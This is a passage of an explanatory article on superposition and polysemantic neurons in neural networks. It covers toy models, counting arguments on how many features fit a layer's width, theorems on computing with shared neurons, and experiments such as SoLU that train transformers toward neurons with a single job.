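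The code also recovers two neighbouring features when both are on. But when features 1 and 3 are on, it recovers neither and instead shows feature 2, which is off. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, describes the same problem: if "dog" and "heart" are active at once, the network might treat the combination as "apple". This failure affects five of the ten possible pairs, so the code is useful only if features are rarely on together. If each of the five features is on half the time, 84 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. This falls to 20 per cent if each is on 10 per cent of the time, and to 2 per cent if each is on 1 per cent of the time.

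That is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A more precise criterion is how often two features occur together. "This text is in French" and "this is Python code" might both be fairly common and still share a direction with little interference, because they rarely occur together.

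Sparse autoencoders can also learn mixed directions, but apparently for the opposite reason. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), autoencoders mix features because they often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each on half the time have zero correlation, but both are on for a quarter of inputs. So a mixed direction in an autoencoder is weak evidence that the model itself mixes the same features.

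If the two dimensions of the pentagon are two neurons, and feature 1 lies along the first, that neuron's value is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. Its top inputs would therefore be a mixture of features. The compressed layer in this toy model has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary and the pentagon can be rotated freely. But no rotation can give each of the five features its own axis when there are only two.

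*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that to establish superposition in a real layer, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, using a stated method of reading them out. It adds that a collection of neuron labels doesn't show how many features there are or how their directions overlap. Based on the pentagon, researchers could also look for superposition by checking whether a text that combines two features that normally occur apart makes the model act as if a third, absent feature were present.

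Elhage and colleagues built into their toy model much of what it might seem to prove. They supplied a list of independent features, made it longer than the number of dimensions, and trained the network to recover each feature. Nobody has such a list for a language model. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. Their experiments show that gradient training can produce superposition, which had been in doubt, but they wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

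### Mixing without superposition

Even in a layer with two neurons and only two features, both neurons can respond to both features. This happens if feature 1 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 has (0.71, −0.71), because each then lies at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The features don't interfere, however, because their directions are perpendicular. When both are on, the activations are (1.41, 0), and the dot product with each direction gives that feature's value, 1. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) attributes this case to a basis that is not privileged, such as that of the residual stream.

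Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each of the two features its own unit, but no rotation does this for the five features in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues test for superposition using WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. If this matrix has an inverse, there is no superposition. The two rotated features give the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has an inverse, while the pentagon gives a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 2, which does not.

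The nonlinearity in an MLP favours aligning features with individual neurons, but this pressure can be weak. Misalignment may do harm mainly when several features are active at once. Two independent features that are each active on 1 per cent of inputs are active together on only one input in 10,000, so weight penalties or training noise may easily outweigh the benefit of keeping them on separate neurons.

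A ReLU layer restricts this kind of mixing. Its activations are never negative, so if two features share a neuron, their directions have a positive dot product and can't be perpendicular. A linear readout can still separate such features without error. For example, if feature 1 produces (1, 1) and feature 2 produces (1, 0), the first neuron responds to both. The second neuron's value is the strength of feature 1, and the first neuron's value minus the second's is the strength of feature 2.

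A neuron that seems to respond to two unrelated things sometimes tracks a single quantity that the computation needs. For example, a network can multiply two numbers with the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, using several neurons to approximate each square. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A neuron that helps compute the first square tracks x + y, so it is active when either x or y is large. The problem has only two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition.

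The features may also not be directions at all. A model could instead give each item its own pattern of neurons that are on or off. Twenty neurons can label about a million items this way, with each neuron on for an arbitrary half of them, and there would then be no short list of features to recover. Such codes are possible in theory but often need implausibly large or precise weights, so training probably doesn't produce them in pure form, though a model that memorises arbitrary facts might do something similar. The strength of activations can also affect their meaning, not just their direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found that scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1, which leaves their direction unchanged, altered the meaning of what later layers computed.

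*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that, in language models, inputs that seem to involve several concepts may also simply share a word. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money looks polysemantic if inputs are sorted by meaning, but it may only be responding to the word. If the activity stops when "bank" is replaced with "shore" in the river texts and "lender" in the money texts, the neuron was responding to the word form.

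### Collisions from a random start

Lecomte and co-authors (2024) describe a second explanation, incidental polysemanticity, which is compatible with superposition. A network starts with random weights, so by chance each feature is connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. Two features can have their strongest connection to the same neuron even when most neurons are unused.

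If 100 features each pick one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs share one on average. With 10,000 neurons, this falls to about one pair in every two training runs. With 10,000 features and 100,000 neurons, there are ten neurons per feature, as in the first case, but about 500 pairs share a neuron.

Such a collision lasts only if something concentrates each feature on a single neuron. In Lecomte's setting, an L1 penalty does this by adding the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. Suppose a feature at full strength could produce the activations (0.8, 0.6) or (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so they represent the feature equally strongly, but the first has a penalty of 1.4 and the second a penalty of 1. Training therefore pushes the feature onto one neuron, usually the one with the head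 start. Lecomte notes that without the penalty every neuron would respond to every feature, but the neuron axes would no longer be special, so it would make little sense to ask about single neurons.

A collision also has to survive training. If two features push a neuron in the same direction, no readout of that neuron can distinguish them, and training on the resulting errors tends to separate them. If they push in opposite directions, as with W = (1, −1), the ReLU removes the interference unless both features are on, so there is little training pressure to move either one. If the signs are random, about half of all collisions are harmless in this way. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, reports a proof by Lecomte and co-authors that a constant fraction of collisions can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features.

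(A neuron with one feature at each sign has two clean poles, so incidental mixing of this kind would barely register in an audit of poles.)

Lecomte and co-authors studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had a direction perpendicular to the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that they established the mechanism in simplified settings, where either a sparsity penalty or noise can preserve the collisions, and also observed it in trained models. This is good evidence that neurons can be polysemantic even when there is room for every feature, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many of the mixed neurons in a large language model began this way.

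Comparing random seeds won't distinguish this explanation from superposition, because under both, features can be paired arbitrarily and the pairs can change from run to run. Widening the layer is more informative. If the set of features is fixed, ten times as many neurons means about a tenth as many collisions. Under superposition, a wider layer may instead store features that the narrower one left out, so the mixing need not fall in the same way. Researchers would still have to count the features to be sure.

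If collisions turn out to be common, the remedy would be to change the starting weights or the penalty. This kind of mixing would come from training rather than the architecture.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

Superposition and random collisions put features together without regard to their meaning. Cammarata now thinks that most of the apparent mixing in language models comes from nearly the opposite process, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends step by step to related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron could easily mistake it for an arbitrary mixture.

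The way training adjusts a ReLU neuron suggests how such a chain could form. When an input leaves the neuron off, its gradient is zero, so that input can't change the neuron's weights. New inputs can only join the chain if they already activate the neuron slightly. Suppose the weighted sum plus bias is 2 for "iy", 0.2 for "diy" and −0.3 for "do it yourself", and that a stronger response to "diy" would improve the model's predictions. Each training step adds a tenth of the "diy" input vector to the neuron's input weights. If that vector's dot product with itself is 4, and its dot product with the "do it yourself" vector is 2, each step raises the value for "diy" by 0.4 and the value for "do it yourself" by 0.2. After two steps they are 1.0 and 0.1. The updates from "diy" have made the neuron slightly active on "do it yourself", so training can now strengthen that response directly.

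These numbers are invented, and Cammarata's own evidence is observational. The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since watched them, and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Comparing saved copies of a model from different points in training could help distinguish growth from a random collision. A neuron that grows offshoots should start responding to new inputs one at a time, each similar to something it already responds to. In a collision, both features should have their strongest connection to that neuron from the start of training, and they need not be related. Superposition favours combining features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are similar.

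Some of the hidden connections are easy to verify. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". Base64 decoding follows a fixed rule, which leaves little room for wishful interpretation, whereas other cases depend much more on judgement.

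### The cat-and-car neuron

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* traces the study of mixed neurons in machine learning back to 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to many types of feature. In 2017 Olah and colleagues published the most famous example, a neuron in Google's 2014 image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. They took such cases as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

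In 2020, *Zoom In*, by Cammarata, Olah and others, described a similar neuron that became a textbook case. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The article was otherwise quite optimistic, and described how one could watch the network assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, AISafety.info's introduction for newcomers, gives what became the standard explanation, that as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature and the neuron just happened to learn to respond to both.

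Cammarata now sees a V shape in both the outline of a cat's pointed face and the front of a car viewed at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK reports that it responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes too, and that round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

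According to HeadTopics, a news aggregator and so not an ideal source, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. This claim is a little weaker than calling the neuron a V detector. A V detector should respond to a plain V on a white background about as strongly as to a cat's face, but a neuron that detects cats and cars might respond much less to the plain V if the shared shape explains only why training put the two together.

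IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Neel Nanda. His complaint about loose standards matters because a vague enough description can fit almost any set of things. A researcher might think of 1,000 descriptions, such as "pointed" or "shiny", that each apply to one kind of object in five. If a neuron responds to four unrelated kinds, the chance that a given description fits all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, so one or two of the 1,000 will probably fit by luck. With eight kinds, the expected number of descriptions that fit drops to about 0.003.

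A description that fits cats, cars, pool tables and trains is weak evidence if Cammarata arrived at it after seeing all of them. It is much stronger evidence if he settled on the V first and then correctly predicted the other examples. Near misses are also useful, because a dobermann has more in common with a fox than a snail does, and "animal faces and vehicles" would have predicted a response to it. *Curve Detectors*, a study of another set of InceptionV1 neurons, set a higher standard by checking images at many levels of activation, not only the highest. For the cat-and-car neuron, it would help to know whether the V shape also accounts for the weaker responses and for the cat legs in the original description, which are a less obvious fit.

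What counts as "unrelated" is also unclear. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a fairly strict criterion, under which a neuron is definitely polysemantic if it combines input features that are independent random variables and don't interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can guarantee this in a toy model. In photographs, whether a cat is present may be nearly independent of whether a car is, but their outlines can still look alike. A neuron that responds to both may be detecting a single contour, so whether it is polysemantic depends on whether we treat the objects or the contour as the feature. A practical way to decide is to test which description better predicts the neuron's activity on new images and its effect on later layers.

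### What a small network does

Under superposition, a network that is short of neurons should store unrelated features together when they rarely coincide, whereas under recursive generalization its neurons should cover broader categories. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for specific cars in larger versions.

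He blames architectural problems for the messy late layers of the original InceptionV1, and says weak interpretability tools made them look worse. When he and Olah first studied the last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If other people agree with those judgements, this would be a strong counterexample, at least in an image model, to the view that neurons respond to unrelated things because space is limited.

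A network with too few neurons to represent "hatchback" and "saloon" separately can learn the broader category "car" instead. This result would not contradict the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition*, because the features there are independent by design and share no broader category. Which of the two results is the better guide to language models depends on whether the features they need are mostly related, like types of car, or mostly independent, like the names of strangers.

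Cammarata also disputes the original circuit-level evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and *Zoom In* presented this as an example of superposition. They assumed that the network stored the car across a combination of neurons and that later neurons would recover it. He now says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This gap is serious because a network can't use a feature in superposition unless something reads it. But the gap may partly reflect where people have looked, since much of the field turned from tracing neurons to training autoencoders.

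## Does a transformer's limited width force neurons to be shared?

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If every token has its own direction in the stream, some of these directions must overlap, because at most 1,600 can be perpendicular to one another. This resembles the shortage of dimensions that produces superposition in the toy models. However, GPT-2 XL has far more neurons than stream dimensions, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total, which is about six for every token in the vocabulary.

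### Crowded streams and crowded neurons

The same count for Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open model that Alibaba released in 2024, gives a similar picture.

| | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 152,064 |
| Width of the residual stream | 1,600 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per dimension | 31 | 19 |
| Neurons per layer | 6,400 | 29,568 |
| Layers | 48 | 80 |
| Neurons in total | 307,200 | 2,365,440 |
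| Neurons per token | 6 | 16 |

A crowded stream doesn't require mixed neurons. Suppose a neuron's input weights equal the comma's direction, a vector of length 1, and its bias is −0.5. On a comma, the weighted sum is 1 and the activation is 0.5. On a token whose direction overlaps with the comma's by 0.025, the weighted sum is 0.025. Adding the bias makes it negative, so the ReLU returns zero. The neuron responds only to commas, although the comma's direction overlaps slightly with those of thousands of other tokens. Conversely, neurons can respond to several features each even when all the features in the stream have perpendicular directions.

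Limited width forces neurons to be shared only if a layer computes more features than it has neurons. We can't determine this from the number of tokens, since a model presumably has features for much besides single tokens, and nobody knows how many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 1, 3 and 12 million of these directions, respectively, were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The count therefore depends heavily on how many directions the researchers allowed, and it was still rising at the largest size.

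Adler and Shavit (2024, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*) think that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, and that giving each its own neuron would be infeasible without a much larger model. A hundred million features would be about 42 per neuron in Qwen2.5-72B. This is the best numerical case for premise 2 (that the architecture makes mixing unavoidable), but it assumes that the model has to compute each direction an autoencoder finds as a separate feature. Many could be combinations of simpler features. For example, "Golden Gate Bridge in French" may not need its own neuron if the model already represents the bridge and the language.

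### How many directions fit?

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the dot product of the two is the first coordinate of the other direction. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square is 1/m on average. A typical dot product is therefore about 1/√m, which is 0.025 for 1,600 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192.

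Choosing the directions carefully hardly improves on this average. For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is known as the Welch bound. For the tokens and width of GPT-2 XL, its square root is 0.0246. A careful arrangement can still avoid the few unusually large overlaps that random directions produce.

If we allow somewhat larger overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the width m. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than ε as long as N is below e^(mε²/4). For 1,600 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 8,100 directions with a maximum overlap of 0.15, or 8.9 million with a maximum of 0.2.

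How many of these features can be active at once is a much tighter limit. When k features are active at full strength, each contributes a small overlap to every other feature's readout. If the directions are random, the total interference is typically about √(k/m). In 1,600 dimensions, this is 0.14 for 30 active features and 0.43 for 300. A neuron that switches on when its readout exceeds 0.5 would then respond wrongly to about one absent feature in 7,700 in the first case, but to one in eight in the second. With 8,192 dimensions and 300 active features, the rate is one in 220. (Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 autoencoder features were active on the average token.)

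### Superposition and the loss

Interference between directions should make a model's predictions worse, but less so in a wider model. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this helps explain why larger language models reliably have lower loss. They trained toy models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and adjusted weight decay to control how many features each model stored.

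Under weak superposition, a model stores only the most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and a model of width m stores about one feature per dimension, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

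Under strong superposition, a model stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. In a model of width m, an overlap of about 1/√m causes a squared error of about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. The toy models followed this rule for three quite different distributions of feature frequency, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when a few features were far more frequent than the rest.

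Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the unembedding matrix at the model's output. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' loss on four collections of text to the formula

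L = C/m^a + constant

where the constant covers whatever does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 series of models, they combined two published relationships. Loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, which together give an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

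Both exponents are close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts, but they don't isolate the effect of width, because the wider models in these families also have more neurons and are mostly deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the layers. They suggest this part falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately.

The overlap measurement is also weaker evidence than it may appear. By the Welch bound, the mean squared overlap of so many directions can't be much below 1/m, and random directions would have almost exactly that value. The lengths of the token vectors are more informative, because a model that did not represent rare tokens would give them vectors close to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude from the lengths and overlaps together that these models use strong superposition.

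Even if Liu and colleagues are right, they measured token vectors at the output layer, not MLP neurons. GPT-2 XL could have the same unembedding matrix whether all or none of its 307,200 MLP neurons were monosemantic. But the results suggest why developers might not want to remove superposition. Among toy models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, and Liu and colleagues propose encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones.

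### Why more width doesn't remove the overlap

In the toy model, superposition persists until there is a dimension for every feature, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) show with a short calculation in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Suppose a layer stores m features in perpendicular directions and drops the others. It can store one more by placing it opposite a feature it already has, which is the same trade-off as when two features share a single dimension. If each feature is active on 0.5 per cent of inputs, this removes about 200 times as much error as it adds. The comparison is the same at any width below the number of features, so an arrangement without overlap is never the best one at those widths for rare, independent features.

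Width affects how many features a model stores. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors close to zero, even though nothing distinguished the features beforehand. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width every feature had a vector. At every width they tested, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

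For n features with k active on average, their theory puts the critical width at roughly k log(n/k), up to a constant factor. With 10,000 features and 50 active, k log(n/k) is about 265. Below the critical width, the loss depends mainly on which features the model drops and only weakly on width. Above it, the loss falls approximately in inverse proportion to width, in agreement with Liu and colleagues.

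Limited width forces a model either to drop a feature or to let it overlap with others, and in this toy model overlap gives the lower loss. The result assumes that features are independent, rare directions. The model's narrow layer also has no nonlinearity, so it is closer to a residual stream than to a layer of neurons. Guo and colleagues warn that they have not checked whether the result extends to other architectures.

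A feature can be partly separate from the others. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by Scherlis and colleagues, treats dividing space among features as an allocation problem. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. It is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if the model doesn't store the feature. The capacities add up to at most m. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. The average for GPT-2 XL's tokens would be 1,600/50,257, or about 0.03.

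Training should give extra capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. Suppose three features with importances of 4, 2 and 1 share two dimensions. If a feature with capacity c adds its importance times (1 − c) to the loss, each extra bit of capacity is equally useful to a given feature, so the best allocation gives the two most important features a dimension each and the third nothing. If the feature instead adds its importance times (1 − c)², extra capacity becomes less useful the more the feature already has. The best allocation then gives the three features capacities of about 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, respectively, so none has a dimension to itself.

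Scherlis and colleagues found all three outcomes in a toy model, which gave the most important features a full dimension each, made less important ones share, and ignored the least important. Sharing was more common for sparser features. It was also more common in some architectures than in others, which counts against the view that sharing is unavoidable in a transformer. Guo and colleagues found a related pattern when they made some features more frequent than others, with the more frequent ones occupying more dimensions and suffering less interference.

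If the dimensions are neurons, a feature with a capacity below 1 must share at least one neuron with another feature, because two directions can have a nonzero dot product only if some neuron takes part in both. But allocation models assume a fixed number of dimensions. They show how a network might divide its neurons, but not whether someone could give it more.

### Computing with mixed neurons

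A network that stores features hasn't yet computed anything from them, and MLP neurons are there to compute. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, therefore studied a layer that receives m yes-or-no features and has to work out, for every pair, whether both are on. This operation is called a logical AND. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair:

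ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, so every neuron is monosemantic. But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs.

Hänni and colleagues do it with far fewer neurons:

1. Connect each neuron, with weight 1, to a random selection of the features.
2. Give it a bias of −1, so that it is active only if at least two of its features are on.
3. To check whether features A and B are both on, average the activations of all neurons that have connections to both.

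Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and there are 1,000 features, and each neuron has a 5 per cent chance of connecting to any given feature. Features A and B then share about 25 neurons. If only A and B are on, all 25 have an activation of 1, so their average is 1. If A is on with an unrelated feature C instead, only the neurons that also connect to C are active, and the average is about 0.05. If two unrelated features, C and D, are on, it is about 0.0025. The same holds for other pairs, so the layer has computed nearly half a million ANDs with 10,000 neurons. A typical neuron connects to 50 features and so takes part in 1,225 pairs, which makes it very hard to interpret alone.

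The scheme fails when too many features are on. If A and 20 other features are on and B is off, each neuron that A and B share connects on average to one of the 20, so the readout averages 1, as if A and B were both on.

In this example, the number of neurons is the bottleneck, whether or not the residual stream is crowded. *Compressed Computation* (2025) isolates the same bottleneck in a toy model by giving each input feature its own coordinate, so only neurons are scarce.

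According to the theorem, for very large m, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m². The proof uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of neurons the clean solution needs. So the proof doesn't guarantee any saving at that size, although the example suggests that smaller layers can work in practice.

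Hänni and colleagues extend the construction to inputs that are themselves in superposition, and to networks with many layers. They insert extra layers that reduce interference, because small errors would otherwise build up from layer to layer. A network can then carry out a sequence of logical operations on m features with a width of roughly m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, that is about 10,000. Small changes to GPT-2 small's activations often barely affect its output, which they cite as weak evidence that real models correct errors in a similar way.

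### A limit on sharing

The constructions show how many neurons are enough, and Adler and Shavit also used a counting argument to prove how many are necessary. Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, so B bits of weights can specify at most 2^B functions. If there are more possible functions than that, the network can't compute some of them with any setting of its weights.

One of the tasks is to rearrange a list of features in any order the designer chooses. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, this requires 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix with about 1,520 rows. A network with one such layer therefore needs at least that many neurons, however it shares them among features. In general, the bound for m′ output features is proportional to √(m′ log m′), and it also applies to computing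 pairwise ANDs.

To compute m′ features, the paper's construction needs a number of neurons proportional to √m′ × log m′. For a million features, this is about 20,000 neurons if the unstated constant is 1, compared with a million if each feature has its own neuron. The lower and upper bounds differ only by a factor of √(log m′), so they nearly determine how much neurons can be shared in these tasks. A layer with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, but it can store exponentially many.

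The lower bound means that a network with fewer than a certain number of neurons can't do the task. This rules out unlimited sharing of neurons, which is mildly good news for anyone trying to read a network. It doesn't prove that networks must share neurons, because a network with a million monosemantic neurons easily meets the bound.

The bound on the weights also suggests that sharing reduces the number of neurons needed but not the amount of information the weights must hold. In a clean network that rearranges a million features, each neuron reads one input. Specifying that input takes about 20 bits per neuron, or 20 million bits in total, which is close to the minimum of 18.5 million. The clean network is much larger in practice because standard hardware and software handle the weights as a full matrix. A million inputs and a million neurons give a trillion weights, nearly all zero, while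 a shared layer of 20,000 neurons has 400 million.

Keeping the stream narrow reduces the weights and computation that extra neurons need, but the total can still be large. With a stream of 1,600 dimensions, a million neurons in one layer would need 3.2 billion input and output weights, about twice as many as the whole of GPT-2 XL. The case for sharing therefore rests partly on how much computation and storage neurons and weights need, which could change with a design that skips calculations involving zeros.

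### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows that training a language model produces this kind of sharing. According to Adler and Shavit, a later study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found one of their mechanisms in toy networks after ordinary training. In this mechanism, each AND has its own random group of neurons, which both inputs activate. This shows that training can produce such a code, though only in toy networks, and the people who found the mechanism had also proposed it.

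The construction may also not scale to language models. Adler and Shavit's basic version assumes that at most two input features are on. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by up to about v × 2^v × log m, which for ten active features is more than 10,000 times log m. With anything like the 300 active features that Templeton and colleagues allow for, the guarantee is useless. Language models might not need that many neurons, because most active features never interact or because the models can tolerate errors, or they might compute in some other way. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that many real features may be neither sparse nor binary, and that their whole way of looking at computation could turn out to be confused.

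The theorems also do not show that a shared code is unreadable. Hänni and colleagues define a successful computation as one in which a fixed weighted sum of the neurons gives every feature to within a small error. Adler and Shavit use a matrix that recovers each input feature exactly after rounding. Guo and colleagues credit Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, with observing that the critical width is also roughly the width above which a single thresholding step can decode a fixed set of directions.

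All of these decoders require the directions to be known already. In a trained model, researchers have to infer them from the activations. Templeton and colleagues partly did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders that accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations they studied.

Finding a direction that decodes a feature doesn't prove that the model uses that feature. Hänni and colleagues showed that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, even though nobody trained the layer to compute any of them. They suggest that some of the features researchers find with sparse autoencoders may also be present in the activations without affecting what the model does next.

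## Can a transformer be trained so that each neuron has one job?

The theorems about shared neurons don't rule out training a transformer whose neurons each have one job. If the architecture made mixing unavoidable, as premise 2 states, attempts to remove it through training should fail or make the model much worse. Researchers have made several attempts since 2022, and most reduced the mixing, though the drawbacks varied widely.

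### Making neurons compete

The first attempt on large language models changed a single function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU, which treats each neuron separately, with a function that makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the layer's weighted sums. Softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries taking most of the total. If one neuron has a sum of 4 and three others have 0, the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged. If a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1), each output is only 0.25. This difference can push training toward giving a feature its own neuron.

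SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU recovered the performance. With it, models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters did about as well as ordinary ones of the same size, give or take 5 per cent.

To measure readability, team members looked at texts on which a neuron was strongly active, without knowing which model it came from. They had a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. A model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between, so SoLU doesn't account for the whole increase. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose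 only from 33 to 42 per cent. That is a rise from 20 to 25 of the 60 neurons tested from each model, which could easily be chance.

LayerNorm can also undo what SoLU does. Suppose a feature is spread over four of a layer's eight neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks each 1 to 0.18, but LayerNorm then turns the list into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same result as without SoLU. The spread-out feature fades only when some other neuron is strongly active. If the fifth neuron has a sum of 4, the gap between the first four neurons and the three at 0 is about 0.04 after LayerNorm, compared with 0.8 without SoLU.

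Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models used this loophole to keep features that don't line up with neurons. In an informal, unblinded check, one team member sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated texts among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The team took this as moderate evidence for superposition, since performance returned once the model could spread features across neurons again. A forum post, *Interpretability isn't free*, goes further and argues that the result hints at an "insoluble core" to the problem. But the team originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may partly explain why performance returned.

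They have since lost confidence in their readability measure as well. A neuron that seems to respond to one thing when it is strongly active may respond to several when it is weakly active, especially in a model designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

### Clean neurons at the same loss

In a toy model the true features are known, so researchers can test each neuron against them instead of judging it by eye. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, into 64 numbers and trained a layer of ReLU neurons to recover the original values. Like a residual stream, the input has more features than dimensions, but the layer can have any number of neurons. The researchers switched on each feature in turn and called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than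 99.9 per cent of its total response.

Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss, but those trained with small steps (a low learning rate) had many more polysemantic neurons than those trained with larger steps. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic.

Because the clean neurons had negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues started training with every bias near −1. No neuron was active at first, so the network couldn't learn until a small penalty had gradually shrunk the biases enough for neurons to start switching on. The team removed the penalty for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss.

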